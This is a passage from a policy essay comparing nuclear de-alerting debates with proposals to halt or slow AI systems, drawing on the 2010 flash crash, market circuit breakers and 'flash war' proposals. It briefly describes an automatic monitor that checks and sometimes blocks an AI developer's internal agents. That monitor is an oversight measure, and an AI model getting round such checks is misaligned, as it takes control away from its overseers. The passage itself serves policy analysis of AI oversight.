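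If B has submarines at sea that will survive any first strike and can receive an order to launch, A's attack destroys B's silos but still brings retaliation. A then loses most of its reason to strike, and being caught off alert is less disastrous for B. If B's score for being caught off alert rises from 1 to 1.5, B stays off alert whenever *p* is above 1/3. If that score rises above 2, B does better by staying off alert whatever A does, and the race never starts.

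So the argument depends heavily on how safe the submarines are, and Strategic Command's email creates a problem for the defenders. The command relied on the submarines to show that the president never faces "use or lose", but submarines that safe would also remove most of the danger from re-alerting. The command did warn that bringing forces up to readiness in a crisis could be destabilising, but it was describing a case "when none had been on alert", which plans that leave submarines ready at sea avoid. The command also said in the email that the United States could send more submarines to sea and put bombers back on alert in a crisis, so governments already have to manage some re-alerting.

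Defenders reply that nobody should rely entirely on submarines. Deaile and Mauroni warn that a rival might learn to detect them, or might watch the few vessels as they leave port. The Defense Science Board worried that there were so few submarines that an enemy might destroy them one by one over time without being identified, and that the United States would need years to build replacements.

The large number of silos makes the American arsenal harder to destroy. An attacker has to use more than one warhead for each single-warhead missile it destroys, which is why the board considered such missiles stabilising. Deaile and Mauroni counted 450 silos and 45 launch centres in 2015, and estimated that an attacker would need more than 500 weapons to destroy them all. They claimed that without this alerted force, an attacker could eliminate the American arsenal with a few weapons by hitting three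 bomber bases and two submarine bases.

That claim is a reason to keep missiles in silos, but not to keep them on alert. An attacker would need just as many warheads to destroy a missile whose safety switch is pinned. The claim is a much stronger objection to plans to move warheads to a few depots. Bailey and Barish make a narrower argument that also applies to pinned switches. Missiles that survive a first strike but are not ready to fire could be destroyed by a second strike unless crews first reach each silo, possibly through fallout, and get its missile working again.

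They also expect de-alerting to cause problems long before any crisis. A country that practices returning its missiles to alert will get faster at it, and its rival will want to keep up. Without practice, a country may be unable to return them to alert when it needs to. Crews in a hurry could neglect safety, and warheads are easier to steal from storage than from missiles. Even switching a missile off carries some risk, because electrical equipment, such as a light bulb, often fails when turned back on. The 1991 stand-down does not show how serious this problem is, because the Minuteman II missiles never went back on alert.

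### The official rejections of 1998 and 2010

The Defense Science Board reported that every de-alerting scheme proposed so far would make nuclear forces more vulnerable. Critics of keeping missiles on alert mostly feared faults in Russia's warning and control systems, and the board could not see how slowing down American missiles would fix them. It called sacrificing stability for this purpose "unwise in the extreme". Brown and Lewis also credit the board with a warning about re-alerting, but the board's page on the issue is mainly about vulnerable forces and the United States acting alone. The board was open to a negotiated agreement if American leaders became convinced that mutual steps would improve stability.

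It wanted the United States to help Russia improve its warning system instead. Bailey and Barish had similar ideas, including notice of satellite launches and a hotline between the two countries' nuclear commanders. The defenders' alternative has not been tried much either. In September 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange data on missile launches and to consider a joint centre for the purpose. Brown and Lewis report that the centre never opened and that the Obama administration had little success reviving the idea.

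George W. Bush and Barack Obama both campaigned for lower alert levels. In May 2000, Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of a warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" (Blair, 2007). His administration's 2002 nuclear review concluded that American forces were not on hair-trigger alert. Obama's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review kept the existing posture "for the present", on the grounds that lower readiness could give an adversary an incentive to attack before the United States had finished returning its forces to alert.

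The 2010 review considered keeping fewer silo missiles on alert together with keeping fewer submarines at sea. The re-alerting argument is strong against reducing the number of submarines at sea, because a submarine in port is easy to destroy. It is weaker against a plan that changes only the silos, and the sentence Brown and Lewis quote does not distinguish between the two changes.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these reversals. Two presidents from different parties changed course after they gained access to secret assessments, which may mean that the case for alert is stronger than outsiders can see. But the Pentagon both wrote the reviews and operates the missiles, so it may have favored keeping them on alert.

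### Equal times, staged restoration and inspection

In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2013 study for the United Nations, Kristensen and McKinzie argue that alert rests on "circular logic", in which each country keeps its forces on alert because the other does. They believe governments could de-alert in a stable way. The simplest safeguard is to leave weapons that would survive an attack as they are. In *Reykjavik Revisited*, Drell, Goodby and Schultz support many de-alerting measures but would reject any unilateral step that made nuclear forces less likely to survive an attack.

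Governments could also choose measures that take equally long to undo. If A and B both need 24 hours, the window shrinks to whatever head start one of them gets, so a country that works unnoticed for six hours gains six hours. Equal times are hard to arrange because Russia has truck-mounted missiles and the United States does not, and because the two countries' submarines differ in what work can be done on them at sea.

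Countries could also restore missiles in stages, with inspectors watching. Suppose each country has 400 single-warhead missiles off alert and enough equipment to restore 40 a day. If inspectors catch a violation within 12 hours, the cheater is at most 20 missiles ahead, far too few to destroy 400 silos. The limit has to be physical, such as a shortage of cranes or trained crews, because a government planning an attack would ignore a timetable. Bailey and Barish expect the host country to treat inspectors as "enemy agents" in a crisis and restrict their access. Expelling the inspectors would warn the other country, but that warning might set off a race to restore missiles.

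### Why submarines are harder to check than silos

Silos don't move, so satellites can keep watching them and inspectors can return as often as an agreement allows. Bailey and Barish doubt that obstacles on a silo's lid would block it for long, since explosives could clear them. They consider a safety switch almost impossible to monitor, because the other country might have a hidden way to bypass it.

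Removing warheads is more visible but creates other verification problems. Inspectors would have to track each warhead continuously from the missile to storage, and they still could not rule out a secret spare. They would also have to identify warheads without learning their design. Under the treaties of the 1990s, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their shape, but identifying particular types in storage would reveal more.

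Submarines are hard to check because they rely on staying hidden. An inspection at sea would reveal a submarine's position and remove its protection. An inspection in port shows only its condition that day. If the crew takes along the parts needed for a launch, it can refit them unseen a week later. If the parts stay on shore, inspectors can count them, but the submarine has to return to port or meet a supply ship before it can fire, which gives an enemy a chance to find it. Bailey and Barish see no chance of verifying "modified alert". Deaile and Mauroni think no country would let inspectors into its missile submarines or launch centres.

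This difficulty matters less if the submarines' purpose is to survive an attack and retaliate. An agreement could leave them as they are and focus inspections on the silos. But Russia would then have to accept that American submarines near its coast remained ready to fire.

### China's early-warning counterstrike

China has long kept its nuclear forces at low readiness, and advocates of de-alerting could once cite it as proof that a nuclear power can feel safe without launch on warning. It now appears to be raising that readiness. The Pentagon's annual report *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, published in December 2025, estimates that China had a little over 600 warheads through 2024 and is on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030. It also describes China's work on an "early warning counterstrike", which it compares to launch on warning.

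Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, about as fast as the first step in Blair's schedule for the United States. Large ground radars can probably then confirm the attack. In December 2024 China launched several long-range missiles in quick succession, as it would have to do in a counterstrike. The Pentagon believes China has loaded missiles into more than 100 silos across three new fields.

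Korda (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Federation of American Scientists had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm the number of loaded silos. The Pentagon may have had other intelligence. Korda also noted that the three silo fields can hold up to 320 missiles. Using radar to confirm a satellite warning, Korda added, would resemble American and Russian practice. The Pentagon blames corruption for faulty lids on some silos, so some of the equipment may not work as intended.

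Beijing has not confirmed the counterstrike plan. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, describes an official Chinese policy paper from November 2025, a month before the Pentagon's report. In it, China promised to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires and never to use them first. China also said that it was improving its early warning and "rapid response", and blamed American missile defences and war-fighting plans for threatening stability. Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao (2025) dismissed the Pentagon's report as contradictory and out of date in *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon*, a commentary in the state-run China Daily.

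Launching on warning is compatible in principle with China's promise not to strike first, because the other side would already have fired. But if China launched on a false warning, it would break that promise without knowing it.

Both sides of the de-alerting debate can cite China's decision. Defenders of high alert can say that China, after decades of keeping its forces on low alert, has concluded that missiles in silos need to be ready. For Kristensen and McKinzie, it would be another round of the cycle, with American readiness leading to Chinese readiness. A deal between Washington and Moscow alone would now leave out a third country that may be able to launch within minutes. The Pentagon reports that China suspended its arms-control talks with the United States in April 2024 and has shown no interest in wider negotiations, although it gave Washington notice of a long-range missile test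 that September.

### The American guidance under revision in 2026

The United States is rewriting the instructions that govern how its forces would use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026) described the plans in August, drawing on a conference in Omaha and reporting by NBC News. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, are leading the review. Colby told the conference that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options", meaning limited strikes suited to regional crises. According to NBC, the review will also put less emphasis on damage limitation, the requirement that American forces be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used.

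That second change could affect alert, because planners who want to destroy enemy missiles before they leave their silos need weapons that arrive quickly. A weaker requirement to destroy those missiles would remove one reason for keeping American missiles ready. It would leave the other reason, which is to launch American silo missiles before an attack destroys them. Limited options might also create a new need for speed, if planners wanted a small strike to follow soon after an enemy's.

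In Omaha, neither Colby nor Correll spoke at length about long-range forces, and the Arms Control Association's account does not mention any change in alert levels. The law requires the Pentagon to report on the new guidance before putting it into effect, but the association expects that public descriptions of any changes in posture may remain muted.

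## The view that AI has no equivalent of de-alerting

Everyone who plans to take missiles off alert assumes that the missiles will still deter attack. A Minuteman with its safety switch pinned is still in its silo, crews can return it to alert within days, and submarines at sea can retaliate in the meantime. Defenders of alert think de-alerting would weaken deterrence, especially in a crisis, but they do not claim that it would end deterrence immediately.

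The view that AI has no equivalent of de-alerting rests mainly on the fact that an AI system does nothing while it is switched off. A country that de-alerts its weapons, unlike one that disarms, keeps them and most of the benefit of having them. If AI is useful only while it runs, halting it amounts to disarmament for as long as the halt lasts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said of calls to slow AI development that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). However, slower development would leave the Pentagon's current models running.

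The costs of the two kinds of halt also arise differently:

*cost of a day off alert = chance of needing the weapons that day × loss from not having them ready*

*cost of a day out of service = value of that day's work*

Taking missiles off alert carries a small chance of a terrible loss, but on almost every day nobody loses anything. Defenders of alert would add that de-alerting makes the terrible loss more likely. Halting AI causes a certain and immediate loss to people who can complain about it. Even if the two losses were equal on average, the AI halt would be much harder to keep up.

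### How continuous the use is

OpenAI said at the end of September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The figure had been 900 million in February.

Many other people use OpenAI's models without opening ChatGPT, through products that other companies build with them. OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that it was processing more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute for these companies. That rate comes to 21.6 trillion tokens a day, or about 2,600 for every person on earth. Business customers already brought in more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue.

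AI companies are heavy users of their own models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the figure at over 30,000. Anthropic also analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from that platform, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, day and night. The Decoder reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's products. A halt would therefore also slow the engineers who would have to fix whatever caused it.

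The US armed forces have adopted AI very quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) traces its growth over the first six months. Two months after the launch, the Pentagon said it wanted to make advanced AI "the standard for daily operations" (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). By July the platform had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, and Cameron Stanley wanted to extend it to more highly classified work (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). In one week that September, more than two million people used it, about two-thirds of the three million military and civilian staff with access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026).

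Daily use is harder to establish. Constantin describes the 1.5 million users in June as daily users, but that figure probably includes everyone who had used the platform so far, as Stanley's 1.7 million a few weeks later seems to. The half a million "power users" reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) may be a better guide to how many people would miss the platform on the first day without it.

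### What a day's halt would cost

In May 2026 Anthropic stated an annual revenue run rate of $47 billion. A run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This one equals about $129 million a day, or $5.4 million an hour, so a two-week halt would forgo about $1.8 billion in revenue.

Revenue is a poor measure of the total loss, however. Suppose that a day's service is worth *V* to users compared with going without it, that they pay *P* for it, and that by stopping the company saves *C* in electricity and other running costs. Then

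*loss to users = V − P*

*loss to the company = P − C*

*total loss = V − C*

The revenue, *P*, cancels out. It is mainly useful as a minimum for *V*, since customers would presumably not pay more than the service was worth to them.

For most ChatGPT users that minimum is zero. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg. If each of the roughly 1.1 billion who don't pay would want ten cents to go without ChatGPT for a day, they would together lose about $110 million. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's daily revenue, and apart from some lost advertising, none of it would appear in OpenAI's accounts.

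Some Army work gets slower without AI, regardless of the model's price. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Without it, the work would take 85 hours longer each time. Another agent cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the officer whose team built the tools, so they may overstate the savings.

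Revenue can also overstate the loss. Monthly subscribers may get no refund for one lost day, and plenty of work can wait until tomorrow. Customers can also switch to another company while theirs is down, but not if every company stops at once, so halting all of them together would probably cost more than halting them one at a time.

Users' losses from an unplanned failure can far exceed the supplier's revenue. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The cloud-outage insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Delta Air Lines alone put its loss at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's revenue at the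 time was roughly $10 million a day, so its customers lost several hundred times that.

A planned AI halt would probably do less damage than CrowdStrike's update, which disabled whole computers without warning, including the ones airlines used to assign crews. When a chatbot stops, the computer still works, and with some notice a business could arrange for people or ordinary software to take over. But the more a company builds its products on a model, the more a halt would resemble the CrowdStrike outage.

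### A general-purpose technology with many owners

Even a government willing to accept the losses would have to decide what to stop. In 1991 President Bush could take every American bomber off alert with one order, because the government owned the bombers and employed the crews. McNamara (2024) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that governments keep nuclear weapons "strictly under lock and key", but Washington has much less control over the private companies that build AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models that companies built in 2023 and two that governments built. They add that anyone can download many models only a generation behind the best. Nobody can recall those copies, so an order to stop could shut down models on the companies' own servers but would leave the downloaded ones running.

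AI also has no single purpose. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) compares it with electricity and the combustion engine, which became more useful as their performance improved. Its main contrast is that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count. They point out that the same model can do legal work, compose scam emails and help design proteins in a single day. The example is sound, but they disclose in a closing note that Claude largely wrote this part of their paper, so it is weak evidence of what experts think.

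AI has no agreed resting state. A Minuteman missile is at rest when it is in its silo and its motor cannot ignite. For a model, "off" could mean any of several things, which would have very different effects: the company stops taking new requests, cuts off agents but still serves people, goes back to an older version, or stops training a successor.

With software, doing nothing is also not always safe. A missile that stays in its silo harms nobody, but a bank that loses the system that checks payments for fraud has to let all payments through or block them all, and both do harm.

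Other countries would find it hard to see any of this from outside. Dumbacher (2025) argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* that arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that others can observe. She expects this to be of little help with artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI with broad human-level abilities, because she regards it as information technology. She notes that no international agreement has ever restricted the automation of processes, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War.

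Most of these writers were arguing against something other than de-alerting. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) concludes that the nuclear model "would not work at all well for AI", but the model it discusses is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. AI Frontiers likewise objects to copying a system designed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. De-alerting instead changes how an owner operates the weapons it already has, and an owner can do that alone.

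Having many owners is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to de-alert without waiting for Russia, partly because this would reduce the risk of a mistaken American launch whatever Russia did. Similarly, a company that stops its own agents removes the chance that they will do harm. But one AI company can remove less of the total danger than the United States or Russia can. Those two countries hold nearly all the warheads that are on high alert, while a single AI company runs only some of the world's models, and its customers may move to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

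The critics also disagree about whether anyone could control AI through its inputs. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers have got advanced chips into China and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Klyman and Piliero think the comparison with nuclear fuel holds for training, since few countries have enough chips to build the most advanced models, but fails once someone releases a model. Dodge and Hochberg think the United States and its allies could use their control of chips and chipmaking tools against China for five to ten years. If they are right, a government could restrict an input to AI, and their case against a joint limit rests mostly on their expectation that China would cheat.

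### The lessons that some writers keep

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities, but they would still borrow two practices from the Cold War. The first is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without authorisation from using a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each country was safer if the other's weapons had locks. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an AI equivalent, a safety technology "that you would want your competitors to use". The second practice is advance notice. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required the American and Soviet navies to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and governments could similarly announce large training runs or report serious AI accidents.

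McNamara also suggests adapting a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one government makes a limited concession, invites its rival to match it, and goes further if the rival does. The exchange between Bush and Gorbachev in 1991 worked much like this.

These proposals answer the sceptics less fully than they may seem to. A coded lock prevents an unauthorised missile launch but hardly delays an authorised one, and a government can announce a training run and then start it on schedule. Neither measure requires any system to stop operating. Reciprocal concessions could include a halt, but each side would then have to find something it could do without.

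### What can stop, and what can run slower

An operator can't judge the value of each part of an AI system from what would be lost by halting all of it. AI Frontiers argues that AI's strategic value is "continuous, not binary", meaning that it rises gradually with performance. This is a good argument against treating AI like nuclear weapons, but it also implies that a system running slightly below its best keeps most of its value. An operator could therefore slow some activities and leave others alone. Anthropic already does something similar. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action Anthropic's internal agents propose before they carry it out, usually within seconds. In August, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total, while other work continued.

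The United States might lose little by falling slightly behind in readiness, as long as its submarines could still deter Russia. But if the value of AI rises steadily with performance, any reduction in performance by a country or company gives an advantage to rivals that do not make the same reduction.

Running around the clock also does not make a system impossible to stop. Missile crews are on duty day and night, and bombers on airborne alert flew around the clock until better radar warning gave the Air Force another way to protect them.

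An AI user's fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or an employee who still knows how to do the job. Each of these makes a halt less disruptive, but only if the user keeps it ready. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic employee who had not personally written any code for about five months. One person's habits are weak evidence, but if whole teams lose practice, a halt that would have been inconvenient one year could be very disruptive the next.

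Some AI can be stopped without interrupting a public service. A model still in training has no users yet, and an experimental one may serve only a few researchers. If Anthropic stopped its 30,000 internal agents for a day, its research would slow, but people using Claude would probably not notice. Spare servers can also be left idle. Stopping these systems delays work and could lose a company its lead over competitors, but companies did pause some of this work in 2026.

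Armed forces may also build AI for rare use, such as software that stays ready to attack an enemy's networks in a war. Like a missile, it could serve its purpose for years without running. Its owner could store the model separately from the access codes it needs, much as Blair proposed storing warheads beside their missiles rather than on them, without interrupting the armed forces' daily work. AI Frontiers allows that a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage simply by existing. Possessing such a system would then matter more than its daily performance, and the comparison with a nuclear weapon would be much closer.

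## The view that automated systems can be slowed by delays and automatic halts

Stock exchanges depend on software that nobody wants to switch off for long, and regulators have learned to slow it down while leaving it running. People who want to copy this for AI think much of the danger comes from how fast automated systems react to one another. If so, a short delay or an automatic halt where the systems interact could prevent a lot of harm with little disruption. The best evidence for this view is still the crash that Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, was responding to when he asked for "deep breath mechanisms" in computerised markets in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*.

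### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about twenty minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of the summary of their report.

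Traders were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m., orders waiting to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program followed trading volume and ignored price and time:

*contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the last minute*

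Selling in proportion to trading volume works if heavy trading means there are plenty of willing buyers, but that afternoon there weren't. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within moments, probably bought the first contracts and soon began selling them on, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If traders double the volume by passing the same contracts around, it sells 9,000, although nobody new wants to buy. The company sold its contracts in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

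The E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Then, in fifteen seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7%. By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), given to the US Senate by the chairman of the company that owns the exchange, describes why. Many traders leave "stop orders", which instruct the exchange to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each of these sales can push the price down to the next stop order. One stop order for 150 contracts had just driven the price from 1,062 to 1,060.25 and set off others. A second order of the same size took it to 1,056, where more were waiting. The exchange pauses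 the E-Mini when such a chain moves the price by six points, or about half a percent. During the pause the exchange matched no orders, but traders could cancel old orders or enter new ones at a stated price. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had reached 1,097.

The SEC and CFTC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause in slides for a meeting later that month. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was about 4% below the previous day's close at 2:40 and about 9% below it at the low, and it ended the day about 3% down.

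Nobody had to switch off the program that had started the trouble. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 over the next six minutes while prices were rising. The market had mainly needed time for buyers to place orders, and a five-second pause was enough. A pause that short would be useless to a president deciding whether a missile warning was real.

One crash isn't enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery, and Duffy had an interest in saying that it did. But he also compared the E-Mini with individual shares, which had no pause across all exchanges, and some of them kept falling after the E-Mini had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders went to other exchanges, and less than two minutes later Accenture shares sold for one cent. Another of his examples, 3M, doesn't support his argument, because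 by his own times it reached its low almost five minutes before the New York exchange slowed trading in it.

Automatic pauses also caused some of the damage. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, which was sensible for each firm. When many of them stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. Orders then matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to be used, some as low as a penny and others as high as $100,000. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

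### Halts, price bands and a coil of cable

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker, which exchanges introduced after the crash of 1987. According to the SEC, the old rules halted trading when the Dow fell by 10%, 20% or 30%. The circuit breaker did not trigger on 6 May because the Dow fell just under 10%, and Duffy said that only the 20% limit applied at that time of day.

Regulators have since lowered the limits, tied them to the S&P 500, and introduced price bands for individual stocks. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the overnight rule for S&P 500 futures.

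| Rule | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | It falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | It falls 20% at any time | The market closes for the day |
| Price band for one share | The price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |
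| S&P 500 futures overnight | The price moves more than 3.5% within an hour | Trading stops for two minutes |

For most shares, the price band is 5%, 10% or 20% either side of the average price over the last five minutes. Exchanges refuse any trade outside the band, which prevents trades like the one-cent ones of 2010, whereas a halt only responds to a fall that has already happened. All US exchanges apply the bands, so a seller can't avoid a pause by sending the order to another exchange.

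The market-wide breaker had its main test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. *Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020) reports that the S&P 500 was down 7% after less than five minutes of trading on 9 March. Trading was halted on four days that month, according to TD Ameritrade. It resumed in an orderly way each time, although the halts could not stop investors from selling for good reasons. The rules also still had a gap. On 16 March, most overnight trading in S&P 500 futures was subject to a 5% limit, but a popular fund tracking the same index was not, and it lost 11%, according to HowStuffWorks' *What Causes Stock Market Trading to Halt?*.

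Share trading is becoming almost continuous. The SIP Operating Committees' *SIPs Receive SEC Approval for Extended Trading Hours Initiative* (2026) announced that the feeds that collect US share prices will run about 23 hours a day, five days a week, from 6 December 2026. The long overnight break has worked as a halt that nobody needs to trigger, and on weekdays it will shrink to an hour of maintenance. The price bands currently apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

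One exchange, IEX, delays every incoming order, even when markets are calm. A 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable slows each order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). In the US appeals court ruling *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Rosenbaum (2026) explains why such a short delay matters. When a price changes on one exchange, the fastest traders can rush to the others and buy at the old price before the sellers have updated it. News of a price change takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. IEX's software can therefore often detect the change and correct old prices while the fast traders' orders are still in the coil.

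IEX's 350-microsecond delay is too short for a person to make use of, and about 14,000 times shorter than the 2010 pause. It works by removing most of the reward for being slightly faster than everyone else. The trading firm Citadel Securities objected that IEX's plan to use the system for options would discriminate unfairly, but the court rejected its case in May 2026. Companies that run AI agents could use the same idea wherever the agents compete through a single gateway, such as an online marketplace. A short delay for all the agents would reduce the pressure to remove checks to gain speed.

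### China's breaker of January 2016

A halt can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. It closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of the opening. The authorities withdrew it that week.

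After the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would leave them unable to sell until the next day. Let *q* be a trader's estimate of the chance that the market will close early. If it closes, waiting costs her *L*. If it stays open and prices recover a little, waiting gains her *g*. She should sell immediately if

*q × L > (1 − q) × g*

If *L* is 4 and *g* is 1, she sells once *q* is above 1/5. Her sale pushes the index closer to the 7% limit, which raises *q* for everyone else. Economists call this the magnet effect. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the breaker probably sped up the falls rather than causing them. The American limits are further apart. After a first halt at 7%, the market has to fall another 13 percentage points before it closes for the day, so traders have less reason to hurry.

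The fear of re-alerting is similar, because people in both cases act early when they expect to lose the chance to act later. But Chinese traders rushed before the halt, while defenders of nuclear alert describe a race at the end of one, when one country might have its missiles ready hours before the other. Exchanges avoid that second race by reopening for everybody at the same moment, but nobody could do this for nuclear powers.

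### "Flash war" and the proposal for military circuit breakers

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has applied the lesson of the 2010 flash crash to war. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (*Foreign Policy*, 2018), an early statement of the argument, he warns of a "flash war" in which accidents between fast machines spiral out of control. Armed forces automate because quicker reactions win battles. Even those that would prefer to keep people involved may feel they have to match their rivals. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster.

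When both sides use automated systems, those systems react to each other in ways that neither side could test beforehand, because neither has access to the other's software. Each system may follow its instructions correctly and still contribute to an escalation that nobody ordered, much as the fund's program and the high-frequency traders did in 2010. Scharre thinks circuit breakers would be valuable but sees no good way to use them in war, because nobody can make both sides pause.

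*Preventing a flash war*, a short paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a circuit breaker for automated warfare. It was written by an infantry commander, a mathematician and a former bond trader who also served in the Army. The breaker would rely on an "escalation metric" that combines measures such as the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Treaties would require every country to build a breaker into its autonomous weapons and its AI systems for advising commanders. If the fighting escalated too quickly, the breakers would pause or scale back attacks on all sides. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could find out what had happened.

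Keeping the sensors on is the best part of the proposal, because it makes stopping less dangerous. The rest is harder to defend. The paper acknowledges that a battlefield lacks the central control of a stock exchange. It cites the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for cooperation, but that body's inspectors have months or years to check that a country has destroyed its stocks. A military circuit breaker would have to work within seconds, inside secret software that its owner could alter the day before a war. The paper also exaggerates the speed of the market crash. It puts the Dow's fall at over 9% in five minutes, but about 4% had come earlier in the day.

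The paper says that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the breaker. It proposes a metric that detects subtler forms of aggression and an exception that lets defenders respond in proportion. The exception would require software to determine who attacked first, which governments often dispute for years. The paper also concedes that defenders might suffer short-term defeats, and few governments would agree in advance to software that could make them lose a battle. The magnet effect would probably appear as well, because an army that expected an imminent pause would have a strong incentive to seize as much ground as possible before it began.

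### What a workable halt needs

Market halts have worked when one authority could stop everyone, all trading passed through venues under its rules, and the trigger was a price everyone could see. Stopping was also fairly safe, since a trader who can't sell for 15 minutes loses only money, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades afterwards. Armed forces meet these conditions to varying degrees.

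| | Cyber defence | Missile defence | Opposing drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | On the defender's own network | Over the defender's own launchers | None over both sides |
| Shared venue | The network, but attackers ignore its rules | None | None |
| Measurable trigger | Often | Sometimes | Each side has different data |
| Safe halted state | For some actions | Not during a real attack | Only if both sides stop |

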